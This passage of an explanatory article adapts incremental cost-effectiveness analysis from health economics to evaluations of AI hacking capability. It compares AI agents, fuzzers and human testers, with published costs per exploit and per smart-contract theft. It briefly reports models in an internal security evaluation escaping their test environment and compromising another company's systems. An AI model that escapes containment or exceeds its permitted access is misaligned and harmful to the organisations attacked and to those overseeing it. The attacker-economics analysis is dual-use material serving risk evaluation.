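# Measuring dangerous AI capability as marginal cost over the best non-AI alternative

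## What the measure is and where it comes from

Evaluations of dangerous AI capability usually report how often a model succeeds. A model can be a cheap way to attack a system even if its success rate is low. If it breaks into a test system once in a hundred attempts and each attempt costs $1, a success costs about $100 on average, and the cheapest way of getting the same result from human experts may cost many times that. The 1% success rate alone would suggest a weak model. *When Success Rates Mislead*, a December 2025 article from Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, gives the $100 figure and calls it the expected cost per success. Marginal cost over the best non-AI alternative extends this by comparing the AI system's cost and results with those of the people and older software that an attacker would otherwise use.

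A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would help cause serious harm. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) argued that developers need such tests to make responsible decisions about training, release and security, and gave offensive hacking and strong manipulation as examples of what to test for. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), defines a capability as dangerous when it weakens a real constraint on a particular actor's way to a specified harm, so an impressive skill is not necessarily dangerous. The primer compares the actor's money, expertise and equipment to a ladder with some rungs already in place, and treats AI as a source of missing rungs. A state agency and a lone novice start at different heights, so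 the same model can pose very different levels of risk in their hands.

Most of the cost data comes from computer security, partly because a whole attack can take place online and a test can check automatically whether it worked.

### The vocabulary of a security evaluation

In a typical security evaluation, evaluators give the model a target and a goal, such as taking control of a test machine. A run is one attempt, in which the model acts step by step until it reaches the goal or hits a limit the evaluators set. Because a model's output varies between attempts, evaluators repeat the run, often a few dozen or a hundred times. The success rate is the share of runs that reach the goal. Models read and write text in tokens, each a short word or part of one, and providers charge by the token.

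The model is usually looking for a vulnerability. The *vulnerability* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers any weakness in a system, its procedures or its controls that an attacker could exploit. An exploit is the method or code that takes advantage of a vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability that defenders do not yet know about, and NIST's *zero day attack* entry covers any attack that uses one.

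People searched for these flaws with software long before language models existed. Static analysis scans a program's code for likely errors without running it. Fuzzing runs the program on a huge number of inputs, many of them odd (very long, empty, full of special characters), to see which ones make it fail. NIST's *Recommended Minimum Standard for Vendor or Developer Verification of Code* includes both. In a penetration test, skilled people attack a system with its owner's consent, within agreed limits of time and resources. The US government's text on penetration testing, which appears in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-8*, distinguishes it from automated scanning by the testers' expertise.

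A finding is one confirmed result of the kind an evaluator is looking for, such as a valid vulnerability. The comparator is the alternative that the evaluator compares with the AI system on cost and results.

### The formula

The measure is the extra cost of using AI divided by the extra findings that AI brings:

incremental cost per finding = (cost with AI − cost of the alternative) ÷ (findings with AI − findings of the alternative)

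Health economists call this quotient the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio, or ICER. Here the comparison is with the best non-AI alternative, which is the mix of people and conventional tools (fuzzers, static analysers, network scanners) that would serve a given actor best without modern AI.

In a hypothetical case, a team of testers with a fuzzer spends $20,000 on a piece of software and confirms 10 findings. An AI system yields 40 findings on the same software for $26,000, including the cost of checking them. The extra 30 findings cost an extra $6,000, or $200 each. The average cost per finding, which is a method's total cost divided by its own findings, is $2,000 for the team and $650 for the AI system. The $200 figure can't be calculated from those two averages alone. An average is the special case of the formula in which the alternative costs nothing and finds nothing, so reporting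 only the average implicitly assumes that the actor would otherwise have done nothing.

A success rate doesn't measure what a model costs to run or how it compares with the best non-AI alternative. Two models with the same success rate may differ a hundredfold in cost per run, and a model that succeeds every time adds nothing for an actor who could find the same flaws for less with a fuzzer.

The simple formula gives a negative ratio both when AI is cheaper and finds more and when it is more expensive and finds less, so a reader needs to see the differences in cost and in number found as well as the ratio. When the two methods find the same number, the denominator is zero and the ratio is undefined.

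Published figures show how much an average can differ from an increment. In *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026), three versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus attacked GOAD, a practice corporate network with deliberate weaknesses. Each version ran in a harness, the software that gives a model its tools and directs its work. The newest also ran from a direct prompt without a harness. The last column of the table is calculated from the published totals.

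| Configuration | Total cost | Findings | Average cost per finding | Incremental cost per finding over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 with harness | $72.30 | 27 | $2.68 | – |
| Opus 4.7 with harness | $89.70 | 29 | $3.09 | $8.70 |
| Opus 4.8 with harness | $112.40 | 31 | $3.63 | $11.35 |
| Opus 4.8, direct prompt | $148.60 | 18 | $8.26 | dominated |

Opus 4.8 confirmed two more findings than its predecessor, at an additional cost of $11.35 each, about three times its average cost per finding. With so few extra findings, the figure is fragile, and it would have doubled to $22.70 if Opus 4.8 had confirmed one fewer. The direct-prompt configuration is what economists call dominated, because it costs more than another option and achieves no more.

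All four rows are AI systems, so none of these figures measures the marginal cost over a non-AI alternative. The study estimates that a junior penetration tester at $150 an hour would need 8 to 16 hours for equivalent coverage. That would cost $1,200 to $2,400, or roughly 10 to 21 times the cost with the harness. No tester did the work, and the study acknowledges that a deliberately vulnerable network makes an autonomous tool look better than it is. Because the estimate assumes equal coverage, it can show a saving but not a cost per additional finding.

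### Marginal risk and the 2024 framework

The parts of this measure come from separate literatures rather than a single founding text. The comparison with an alternative comes from work on marginal risk, which is the risk that a model adds relative to a stated baseline. The idea is older than its use in AI. GovAI's policy brief *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* mentions nuclear energy and transport as industries that already rely on it.

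In AI, the idea was worked out during the dispute over open foundation models, which are large general-purpose models whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download. A policy brief by Rishi Bommasani, Sayash Kapoor and others urged people to judge the risk of such models "relative to (a) closed models or (b) pre-existing technologies", in the words of *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024). *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) then turned the recommendation into a procedure. Its motivating example was an open language model that can give accurate information about pandemic pathogens, which is less alarming given that the same information is on the internet.

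The procedure has six steps, and Kapoor and colleagues worked through them for the automated discovery of software vulnerabilities:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Here the actors range from individual hackers to states.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. Attackers already had fuzzers and Metasploit, a free penetration-testing framework, and they need only one usable flaw where defenders must cover them all.
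3. Describe the existing defences. Defenders can run the same tools first, protect systems in layers, and pay outsiders who report flaws.
4. Present evidence of the marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated vulnerability discovery with open models.
5. Ask how hard the new risk would be to defend against. Language models had already extended the reach of OSS-Fuzz, a popular fuzzing tool.
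6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, above all that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and would invest in using them.

They concluded that the marginal risk in this area was low, but already considerable for sexual images altered without the subject's consent. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six incomplete. They added that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong, but it cannot establish by itself that open models increase the risk.

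The February 2024 verdict on vulnerability discovery has held up poorly. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in an internal security evaluation had exploited a previously unknown vulnerability, escaped their test environment and compromised systems at another AI company, Hugging Face. Those models were not open, so the incident does not settle what open release adds, but it does show how quickly an answer at step four can become outdated.

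The procedure has lasted better. Steps two and four, which describe the alternative and then show what the model adds to it, amount to the cost measure in words, but the framework lacks a unit. Cost appears only in step six, where a forecast that models will become cheaper to use is one of the assumptions that could change an assessment. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledged that their framework cannot weigh a model's benefits against its marginal risk. The cost measure has the same problem, because a low price per extra vulnerability is available to defenders as well as attackers.

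Official and industry guidance has since adopted the comparator. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from an association of AI developers, describes safety frameworks as especially valuable where a model is more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools". NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft for public comment, comes closest to combining the comparator with cost. It advises developers to assess marginal risk against the tools that attackers already have, and its next recommendation lists a lower cost of malicious activity among the new risks to consider. The draft does not specify how to express that cost relative to existing tools.

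### Where the cost side comes from

Security researchers have an older reason to care about price. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) traces it to Ross Anderson's 2001 argument that bad incentives cause insecurity at least as much as bad engineering does, and takes the sharpest recent version from Adam Chlipala. Chlipala argues that most software was never well defended, but that a small number of experts worked on what the zero-day market paid for, and everything else was safe because it was not worth attacking. If that is right, a fall in the cost of discovery exposes software that nobody had bothered to attack, even if the new method finds nothing an expert could not have found. Cheaper discovery also lets defenders scan their own code before they ship it.

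People who test AI models began measuring cost because a model's score depends on how much is spent running it. Testers commonly allow enough tokens for the score to level off, then report that score. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, describes the reverse procedure, which fixes a target score and reports the least spending that reaches it. The result is finite only if the model can reach the score. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has adopted Irregular's cost per success to judge whether a cyber task is economically feasible. Neither metric requires a comparator, but one would be easy to add. The difference between METR's figure and a human tester's bill for reaching the same score is the numerator of the formula.

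The formula as a whole comes from medicine, where buyers of treatments have long had to ask what a more expensive option adds. In *Users' guide to the orthopaedic literature*, Tanner, Sprague and Jeray (2008) explain to surgeons that a full economic analysis compares both the costs and the outcomes of at least two treatments. By that standard, even an exact price per AI finding is an incomplete analysis, because it doesn't compare the AI with an alternative.

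*Re-interpreting the data on the cost and effectiveness of population screening*, a paper on bowel cancer in Australia, uses a hypothetical example to show why the increment matters to a buyer. One intervention gains 150 years of life for $145,000, or $967 per year of life. A bigger one gains 250 for $300,000, or $1,200 per year of life. Someone who could already have the smaller intervention would pay $155,000 more for another 100 years of life, or $1,550 for each, even though the two averages look close.

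### Costs, quality and the comparator

Three difficulties recur in filling in the formula for AI. The costs are uncertain, even on the AI side. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (2026) examines a campaign that led to 22 accepted vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser. The model bill is not public, but if it was between $5,000 and $20,000, model use cost $227 to $909 per accepted vulnerability. The campaign also took about five reports for every vulnerability accepted, and experts had to triage them, discarding false or trivial ones. At half an hour to two hours per report, triage adds $255 to $2,545 to the cost of each accepted vulnerability, so human labour may account for most of what is counted as the cost of AI. Costs also vary by system. *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (2026) puts the known AI cost per matched vulnerability between $0.47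 and $21.92 across one set of 20 applications.

The findings also differ in quality, but the denominator counts them equally. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), an AI agent named ARTEMIS reported some misconfigurations in TinyPilot, a remote-control tool, and moved on. Through the same tool, 80% of the human testers reached a far more serious flaw that let them run their own code on a Windows machine.

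The result depends on which alternative is used for comparison. In the hip-implant study that Tanner and colleagues use as their example, the obvious comparator for the new bearing surfaces was the one surgeons used most. Attackers have no such standard option, and the best non-AI alternative may be a staff of experts for a state agency, but a free scanner or nothing for a novice. The comparison should also include other people's efforts. *After Cheap Discovery* cites Eric Rescorla's point that a flaw is worth less than it seems if someone else would have found it anyway. The date of the baseline matters too. A pre-AI baseline excludes modern AI systems, while a post-AI baseline includes the models already available. A new model that looks like a great advance on fuzzers and hired testers may add little to the model released the month before. Some developers' policies weigh a model's risk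 against that of their competitors' models, a practice that GovAI calls unusual.

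## The method borrowed from health technology assessment

A new drug usually competes with an older drug rather than with no treatment, and the older drug may work almost as well for much less money. Health technology assessment is the work of deciding whether the difference is worth paying for. In England, committees at the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) do this by comparing a treatment's costs and benefits with those of existing care. When a committee recommends a treatment, the National Health Service (NHS) is legally required to fund it, normally within three months. NICE (2022) sets out the method in a manual, last updated in March 2026, and most of it can be applied to software vulnerabilities by changing the units.

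### From a ratio to a decision

A committee starts with the incremental ratio and counts health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which combine how long people live with how well. If a drug costs £15,000 more per patient than existing care and adds half a QALY, the ratio is £30,000 per QALY. To decide whether to buy the drug, the committee also needs a threshold, which is the most it will pay for one more unit of benefit.

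Below £25,000 per QALY, NICE's committee normally bases its decision on the cost-effectiveness estimate. Between £25,000 and £35,000, it must also discuss how certain the estimate is, which benefits the QALY misses and how the treatment affects health inequalities. Above £35,000, the higher the cost per QALY, the stronger the case for the treatment must be.

The threshold is based on opportunity cost. The NHS has a fixed budget, so money for a new drug comes out of other care, and the threshold should equal what the NHS was paying for each unit of health that other care produced. NICE admits that it lacks the data on competing programmes to calculate this precisely, which is one reason it uses a range.

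The same reasoning gives a second way to present the result. *Avoiding opportunity cost neglect in cost-effectiveness analysis for health technology assessment* defines a treatment's net health benefit as its health benefits in excess of the health opportunity costs:

net health benefit = QALYs gained − (extra cost ÷ threshold)

At a threshold of £25,000, the extra £15,000 spent on the drug would have bought 0.6 QALYs elsewhere in the health service. The drug adds only 0.5, so paying for it slightly reduces the population's overall health. At £35,000, the same money would have bought about 0.43 QALYs elsewhere, so the drug produces a net gain of about 0.07 QALYs. NICE asks for the calculation at both values.

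Multiplying through by the threshold turns health into money, and that version suits security better:

net benefit = willingness to pay × findings − cost

An actor who knows what a finding is worth can compute this for each method and choose the method with the highest result. The calculation involves no division and works for any number of methods.

### The cost-effectiveness plane

Economists draw the comparison on a graph called the cost-effectiveness plane, with the comparator at the centre. A new method lies to the right if it achieves more, to the left if it achieves less, and higher up if it costs more. The four quadrants are named after compass points.

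| Quadrant | AI system against the alternative | Sign of the ratio | Better choice for the actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| North-east | Costs more, finds more | Positive | AI, if the ratio is below willingness to pay |
| South-east | Costs less, finds more | Negative | AI |
| North-west | Costs more, finds less | Negative | The alternative |
| South-west | Costs less, finds less | Positive | AI, if the ratio is above willingness to pay |

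In the south-east and north-west quadrants, one method dominates the other, so choosing between them requires no threshold. The ratio is useless there, even for ranking options within one quadrant. If two AI systems each save $1,000, but the first finds 10 extra flaws and the second finds only one, their ratios are −$100 and −$1,000 per extra flaw. The second has the lower ratio, although the first is plainly better.

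The other two quadrants involve a real trade-off, and the algebra explains why the rule reverses between them. AI has the higher net benefit when

willingness to pay × difference in findings > difference in cost

If AI finds more, dividing both sides by the difference in findings keeps the direction of the inequality, so the ratio must be below the willingness to pay. If AI finds fewer, the difference is negative and dividing by it reverses the inequality, so the ratio must be above the willingness to pay. In the south-west quadrant, the ratio is the saving per finding given up, so a buyer wants it to be large.

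NICE faces this case when a drug is cheaper and slightly less effective than existing ones. It applies its usual threshold of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY, so in effect the drug has to save at least that much for every QALY patients lose. NICE's manual recommends net health benefit as particularly informative here, and also when there are several comparators or the differences in cost or effect are small. AI evaluations often meet all of these conditions. For example, the three versions of Claude Opus that attacked a practice network in the previous section were each two findings apart.

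Small differences in effect also make cost-effectiveness ratios hard to analyse statistically. By the late 1990s health economists had put considerable effort into confidence intervals for these ratios. Stinnett and Mullahy (1998), in *Net Health Benefits*, argued that theoretical limitations made such intervals inappropriate in many situations, and proposed using net benefit instead. If the data are consistent with AI finding either slightly more or slightly less than the alternative, the plausible ratios include arbitrarily large positive and negative values. A ratio of −$500 could mean either that AI costs less and finds more, or that it costs more and finds less. Net benefit changes smoothly as the difference in effect crosses zero.

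With three or more methods, the manual calls for a fully incremental analysis. The analyst ranks the options by how much they achieve, removes any that another option dominates, and compares each remaining option with the one below it. The analyst also removes any option that is less cost effective than a combination of two others, even if no single option is both cheaper and better. NICE calls such an option extendedly dominated, and the worked example below includes one.

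### The sixth stool test

The classic demonstration that an average can mislead uses findings rather than QALYs, so it closely resembles the vulnerability case. Colon cancers can bleed, and the guaiac test checks for traces of blood in the stool. In the early 1970s, the American Cancer Society recommended six tests per person. In 1975, Duncan Neuhauser and Ann Lewicki asked in the *New England Journal of Medicine* what the sixth test gained.

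The teaching text *Cost-effectiveness analysis* (Baker, 1999) reworks their calculation test by test. It assumes that 72 out of 10,000 people have cancer and that each test detects 11 out of 12 cancers. Anyone who tests negative takes the next test. The costs include follow-up examinations for everyone who tests positive, many of whom are healthy because the test is falsely positive in 3% of people without cancer.

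| Test | Cancers found by this test | Cost of adding this test | Cost per extra cancer found | Average cost per cancer so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | $77,600 | $1,200 | $1,200 |
| 2 | 5.5 | $30,200 | $5,500 | $1,500 |
| 3 | 0.46 | $22,500 | $49,000 | $1,800 |
| 4 | 0.038 | $17,900 | $470,000 | $2,100 |
| 5 | 0.0032 | $15,000 | $4.7 million | $2,300 |
| 6 | 0.00027 | $12,500 | $47 million | $2,400 |

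The average cost per cancer found, shown in the last column, only doubles between the first test and the sixth, because the 66 cancers that the first test finds stay in the denominator throughout. The cost of finding one more cancer rises roughly 40,000-fold, but someone who looked only at the average would think six tests were a bargain.

The $47 million figure is an extrapolation of what it would cost to find one more cancer with a sixth stool guaiac test, and nobody ever spent that sum. At about $1.25 a person, roughly 38 million people would have to take the sixth test for it to find one cancer that the first five had missed. The figure became famous and drew a reply from Brown and Burrows (1990), *The sixth stool guaiac test: $47 million that never was*. In a comment in the same issue of the *Journal of Health Economics*, *The long debate on the sixth guaiac test*, Gatsonis (1990) used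 the subtitle to call for a move to "new grounds".

The arithmetic in the table is correct, but its weak point is the assumption that the tests are independent. Under that assumption, a sixth test still has an 11/12 chance of detecting a cancer that the first five missed. *Effectiveness, benefit harm and cost effectiveness of colorectal cancer screening in Austria* says that dependence between repeated tests is likely, and that sensitivity may be substantially lower in people who have already had a false negative. The study varied the sensitivity of its stool tests from 0 to 100% to see how much this mattered.

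The sixth test's cost per extra cancer found depends heavily on what is assumed about the cancers that earlier tests missed. Suppose, for illustration, that the first test still catches 11 cancers in 12 but each later test catches only half of those that remain. More cancers are then left for the sixth test, which finds about 0.19 per 10,000 people instead of 0.00027. At the same cost of testing, each extra cancer found costs about $67,000 instead of $47 million, roughly a 700-fold drop. If the remaining cancers never bleed, the sixth test finds none and its cost per extra cancer has no finite value. In both cases, the average cost per cancer over all six tests stays near $2,400.

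The sixth test may never have been a separate choice. Eddy (1981), in *Screening for Colon Cancer*, a case study for the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, described how doctors used the test. Patients took two samples from one stool on each of three consecutive days, because blood may be unevenly mixed in the stool and bleeding can be intermittent. Each slide held two samples, and a package of three slides cost the physician about 75 cents. The practical decision was therefore whether to screen for a third day, which would combine the fifth and sixth tests. Using the table's numbers, the incremental cost of that third day is about $8 million per extra cancer found, which is still very high but about one-sixth of the famous figure for the sixth test alone.

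Baker reports that the American Cancer Society recommended fewer tests after the 1975 article appeared. In 1981 Eddy still described six samples as current practice, so any effect on doctors was slow or incomplete.

An evaluator who runs an AI model a hundred times on the same code is in much the same position as the screeners. The early runs find the easy flaws, so an average over all hundred overstates what the later runs add. The value of the hundredth run depends on whether the model can occasionally find the flaws that the first 99 runs missed or cannot find them at all. An evaluator would have to record which run found which flaw, because the total number of findings doesn't distinguish between these cases.

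### Three ways to search the same software

The hypothetical numbers below illustrate the rest of the method. An actor wants to find vulnerabilities in one piece of software and can choose between a fuzzer, an AI agent and a team of human experts. The costs include triage, and all findings are equally useful.

| Method | Cost | Findings | Average cost per finding | Incremental cost per finding over the row above |
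|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzer | $2,000 | 4 | $500 | $500 (over doing nothing) |
| AI agent | $5,000 | 9 | $556 | $600 |
| Human team | $30,000 | 10 | $3,000 | $25,000 |

Before AI, an actor who wanted more findings than the fuzzer could offer had to hire the human team, paying $28,000 more for six more findings, or $4,667 each. The AI agent supplies five of those six for $600 each. The human team still finds one flaw that the agent misses, but that flaw now costs the remaining $25,000. The team's skill and price haven't changed, but it looks like worse value because a cheaper method now finds the easier flaws, much as the first guaiac test leaves little for the sixth to find.

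Which method an actor should choose depends on what a finding is worth to them:

| Willingness to pay per finding | Net benefit: fuzzer | Net benefit: AI agent | Net benefit: human team | Best non-AI alternative | AI's advantage over it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | $10,000 | $22,000 | $0 | Fuzzer | $12,000 |
| $10,000 | $38,000 | $85,000 | $70,000 | Human team | $15,000 |
| $30,000 | $118,000 | $265,000 | $270,000 | Human team | −$5,000 |

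An actor who values a finding at $3,000 would not have hired the experts before AI, because each of the six extra findings cost $4,667, so the right comparator is the fuzzer. An actor who values a finding at $10,000 would have hired the experts, so they are the right comparator for the AI agent. If a finding is worth $30,000, the experts are still the best choice after AI arrives, because the one flaw that only they find costs $25,000.

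The comparator changes with the actor even though the methods, their prices and their results stay the same. An evaluator who uses "human experts" as the baseline is assuming something about who the attacker is and how much they have at stake.

The agent is the best of the three methods for anyone whose willingness to pay lies between $600 and $25,000. Its advantage over the best non-AI alternative rises from zero at $600 to a peak of about $20,300 at $4,667, where the actor would otherwise be undecided between the fuzzer and the experts, then falls back to zero at $25,000. On these numbers, AI helps actors in the middle most, because they want more than a fuzzer finds but can barely justify a team of experts.

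A fourth option illustrates extended dominance. Suppose a commercial scanner costs $4,000 and finds five flaws. Before AI, it was the best buy for anyone willing to pay between $2,000 and $5,200 per finding. Once the agent is available, the scanner is ruled out, even though it is cheaper than the agent and finds more than the fuzzer. An actor with many similar targets could fuzz half of them and use the agent on the rest, for an average of $3,500 and 6.5 findings per target, which beats the scanner on both counts. The scanner still belongs in the pre-AI baseline, however. For an actor willing to pay $3,000 per finding, it would have been the best non-AI alternative, and leaving it out would overstate the agent's advantage by $1,000. An evaluator who removes dominated options after adding AI to the list may therefore remove the correct comparator.

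The $600 is the price per finding of switching from the fuzzer to the agent. It doesn't measure what the agent would find if the actor doubled its budget. Birch and Gafni criticise health economists for treating a comparison between two interventions as if it measured the effect of a small change in the scale of one. The guaiac figure is a marginal cost because it describes one more round of the same test, but a figure comparing AI with human experts usually isn't, even when people call it one.

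### When the cheaper method finds less

Two rows of the net benefit table produce positive cost-per-finding ratios with opposite meanings. For the actor at $3,000, the agent costs $3,000 more than the fuzzer and finds five more flaws, so each additional finding costs $600. For the actor at $10,000, the agent costs $25,000 less than the human team and finds one fewer flaw. Dividing −$25,000 by −1 gives $25,000 per finding, which is the amount saved for the finding given up.

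The second actor gains more from AI than the first, $15,000 against $12,000, because it saves $25,000 by giving up one flaw worth $10,000. A report that listed "$600 per finding" for the first actor and "$25,000 per finding" for the second would misleadingly suggest that AI is a better deal for the first.

Changes in the ratio over time are just as easy to misread. If a new version of the agent found only eight flaws for the same $5,000, its ratio against the human team would fall from $25,000 to $12,500. A reader who took the ratio for a price would conclude that AI had become twice as cost-effective, when it had become worse. If instead the agent still found nine flaws but its cost halved to $2,500, the ratio would rise to $27,500, and the same reader would mistake the improvement for a decline.

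This quadrant is likely to be common in security, since a cheap AI agent can miss serious flaws that most human testers find, as ARTEMIS did with TinyPilot. When a model is much cheaper than experts but slightly less thorough, the ratio is positive and a high ratio favours the model. Reporting net benefit at a few stated values, or the differences in cost and effect separately, removes the ambiguity.

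### When the buyer is an attacker

NICE decides what the NHS should buy, whereas an evaluator of dangerous capabilities wants to predict what an attacker will do with a tool. The benefit in the formula is a benefit to the attacker and a harm to everyone else, so a low incremental cost, which would count in a treatment's favour, is a reason for concern.

Reversing the sign is simple, but the evaluator also has to reverse the direction of caution. A NICE committee is normally warier of recommending a treatment when the evidence is uncertain, and if the evidence is poor it can decline and ask for more research. That makes sense when the risk is wasting money on something that doesn't work. An evaluator who treated uncertain evidence the same way would presume a model expensive or ineffective until someone proved otherwise, and would miss the cases that matter. If the incremental cost of an attack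 could plausibly be $600 or $6,000, a cautious evaluator has to take the lower figure seriously.

The threshold is harder to transfer. Health has a public number, although it owes less to economics than its role in the formulas might suggest. NICE could not raise its range until it received a direction from the Secretary of State. *NICE's new cost-effectiveness threshold*, an analysis from the Office of Health Economics, a research organisation, notes that the increase from £20,000–£30,000, the first in 20 years, came as part of a trade agreement with the United States, and raises the question of whether any evidence lay behind the new figures. NICE expects the increase to add three to five medicines a year to the 70 or so it already recommends. Still, everyone involved knows the number, and a drug company can work out in advance roughly what its product must achieve.

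No agency sets a threshold for attackers. A criminal group, an intelligence service and a teenager each have their own, which they don't publish and which may vary by target. An evaluator can avoid part of this problem by reporting the thresholds at which the best method changes, instead of assuming a value. In the example, AI is the best method for an attacker willing to pay between $600 and $25,000 per finding, and an evaluator can report that range without knowing any particular attacker's threshold. A claim about risk also requires an estimate of how many attackers fall within the range, which the method doesn't provide.

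An actor's willingness to pay can also exceed its ability to pay. The $30,000 human team has a higher net benefit than the fuzzer for an actor who values a finding at $10,000, but an actor with only $8,000 could not have hired the team. For that actor, the best non-AI alternative is the fuzzer, and the AI agent is the first affordable method that finds more. The NHS also has a limited budget, but its threshold is meant to reflect that limit. An evaluator has to consider a small attacker's budget separately.

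The deepest difference concerns what stays fixed. A health service has a given group of patients and chooses one course of treatment for each of them, so the useful question is what a better treatment adds for the same patient. An intelligence agency that wants to get into one ministry's network is in a similar position. Many criminals aren't, because any vulnerable company will do. Give such a criminal $30,000 and an unlimited supply of similar targets, and the figures from the example become:

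- 15 targets with the fuzzer, for 60 findings
- 6 targets with the AI agent, for 54 findings
- 1 target with the human team, for 10 findings

The fuzzer is the better choice for this actor because it has the lowest average cost per finding. NICE's opportunity-cost reasoning leads to the same answer. The criminal can always get another finding for $500 by fuzzing another target, so the right threshold is $500, and the agent's extra findings exceed it at $600 each. If the agent's cost fell from $5,000 to under $4,500, its average cost per finding would drop below $500 and the whole budget would move to AI. A small price cut could therefore move indiscriminate attackers entirely to AI while hardly affecting an actor with a single target, for whom the agent was already the best choice across a wide range of values.

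Findings also don't add up the way QALYs do. A year of life gained by each of ten patients counts ten times as much as a year gained by one, and the net benefit formula relies on that kind of addition. An attacker who needs a single way in may value the first usable flaw at $50,000 and the next nine at almost nothing. In the example, that attacker should stop after using the fuzzer to find four flaws for $2,000, because the AI agent's higher count adds almost no value. The result changes if none of the fuzzer's four flaws lets the attacker in and one of the agent's nine does. For attackers of this kind, the comparison should use the cost of getting at least one flaw that works, which depends on the quality of the findings as well as their number.

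## What AI runs cost when measured on their own

An attacker who needs only one way into a system pays for every attempt up to and including the first that works. Irregular estimates this expense as the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number that succeed. Like most published prices for AI attacks, this figure includes no comparison with a non-AI alternative.

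Irregular gave a leading model two challenges, with these results:

| Challenge | Success rate | Average cost per run | Average cost of a successful run | Failed runs per success | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misused cryptography | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | 58 | $224 |
| Moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | 23 | $965 |

The success rate determines how many failed runs an attacker pays for per success. Successful runs cost less because they end early, whereas failed ones can continue to the evaluators' limit. On the network challenge, the successful run accounts for only about $7 of the $965, and 23 failures at roughly $42 each account for the rest. An attacker can't tell in advance which run will succeed, so pricing the attack at $7.15 would understate its cost by a factor of 135.

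If every run has the same independent chance of success, the calculation is simple:

expected cost per success = average cost per run ÷ success rate

The result is an average, and an unlucky attacker will pay more. At a success rate of 4.16% per run, an attacker who buys 24 runs for about $965 still has a 36% chance of getting nothing. A 95% chance of at least one success takes 71 runs, which could cost about $2,900. These estimates assume the runs are independent. Attempts on a single target may all fail for the same reason, as with the repeated stool tests, and then further runs help less than the formula predicts.

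### An early estimate with an assumed human cost

Researchers were pricing AI attacks this way before Irregular named the metric. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), Fang, Bindu and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on 15 publicly known flaws that many system owners might not yet have patched. Given the public description of each flaw, GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 at least once in five attempts, and 40% of all runs succeeded. A run cost $3.52 on average, so each success cost an average of $8.80.

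For comparison, they gave a rough estimate of $25 per flaw for a human expert, assuming 30 minutes of work at $50 an hour, and concluded that the AI agent was already 2.8 times cheaper. The hourly rate came from an earlier paper, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites* (2024), which derived it from an assumed salary of $100,000 a year. That paper estimated that a human would cost about $80 for its own task, roughly eight times as much as the AI, and cautioned that a full analysis would require knowing how criminal hacking organisations work.

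The 2.8-fold saving depends on those assumptions. An expert who needed only 10 minutes would cost $8.33, slightly less than the GPT-4 agent. At $150 an hour, the rate assumed for a junior tester in the study of a practice corporate network, 30 minutes would cost $75, more than eight times as much as the agent.

The AI figure of $8.80 is the cost per successful run, and the cost per flaw is higher because several runs could succeed on the same flaw. The 75 runs, five on each of 15 flaws, would have cost about $264 and produced 30 successes on 13 different flaws. That is about $20 for each of the 13 flaws, although an attacker who stopped after the first success on each would pay less.

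The price also covers only exploiting a flaw that someone else had found. Without the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited only one of the 15 flaws, with five attempts at each. It took nearly as many steps per run as it did with them, so if its runs cost about the same, all 75 runs would have cost around $260 and exploited one flaw.

### Smart contracts and the cost of searching

Smart contracts are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money automatically, so an exploit can be valued by the money it would steal. Other security findings rarely have a known value. Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a research project with Anthropic, assembled 405 contracts that real attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025 and tested ten models on them in simulation. With eight attempts per contract, the models collectively exploited 207, for $550.1 million in simulated theft.

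Some of those attacks may have been in the models' training data. Of the 34 contracts attacked after that data ended, three models together exploited 19, worth up to $4.6 million. Two of the 19 accounted for 92% of the money, so the total is a poor guide to the value of a typical contract.

Neither total is a profit. The benchmark includes only contracts known to be vulnerable, while a real attacker would also pay to search contracts with nothing to find. Xiao and colleagues therefore also tested GPT-5 on 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws. Running it once on each contract cost $1.22 on average and $3,476 in total. It found two vulnerable contracts, at a cost of $1,738 each. The exploits were worth an average of $1,847 each, so the average profit was $109 per exploit.

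GPT-5 succeeded in only 0.07% of its runs and still covered the cost of using the model. In the previous section's terms, the $109 is the net benefit per finding compared with doing nothing. But the margin is thin. If GPT-5 had found only the more valuable flaw, worth about $2,500, the search would have lost nearly $1,000, though the same flaw could have yielded nearly $19,000 in June, when there was more money to take.

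Other people also found both flaws. A real attacker exploited the smaller one four days after the AI agents found it, and an independent researcher recovered the money that the other had put at risk. Nobody knows whether either of them used AI. For these two contracts, the agents may have added little except a few days' head start, which the $1,738 doesn't reflect.

A later test covered revenue but not the cost of the runs. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) updated the benchmark with 12 newer attacks. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, reproduced all 12, earning $35 million in simulated revenue. The contracts were again known to be vulnerable, so the figure can't show whether an attacker who had to search for such contracts would make money.

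### A thousand runs on OpenBSD

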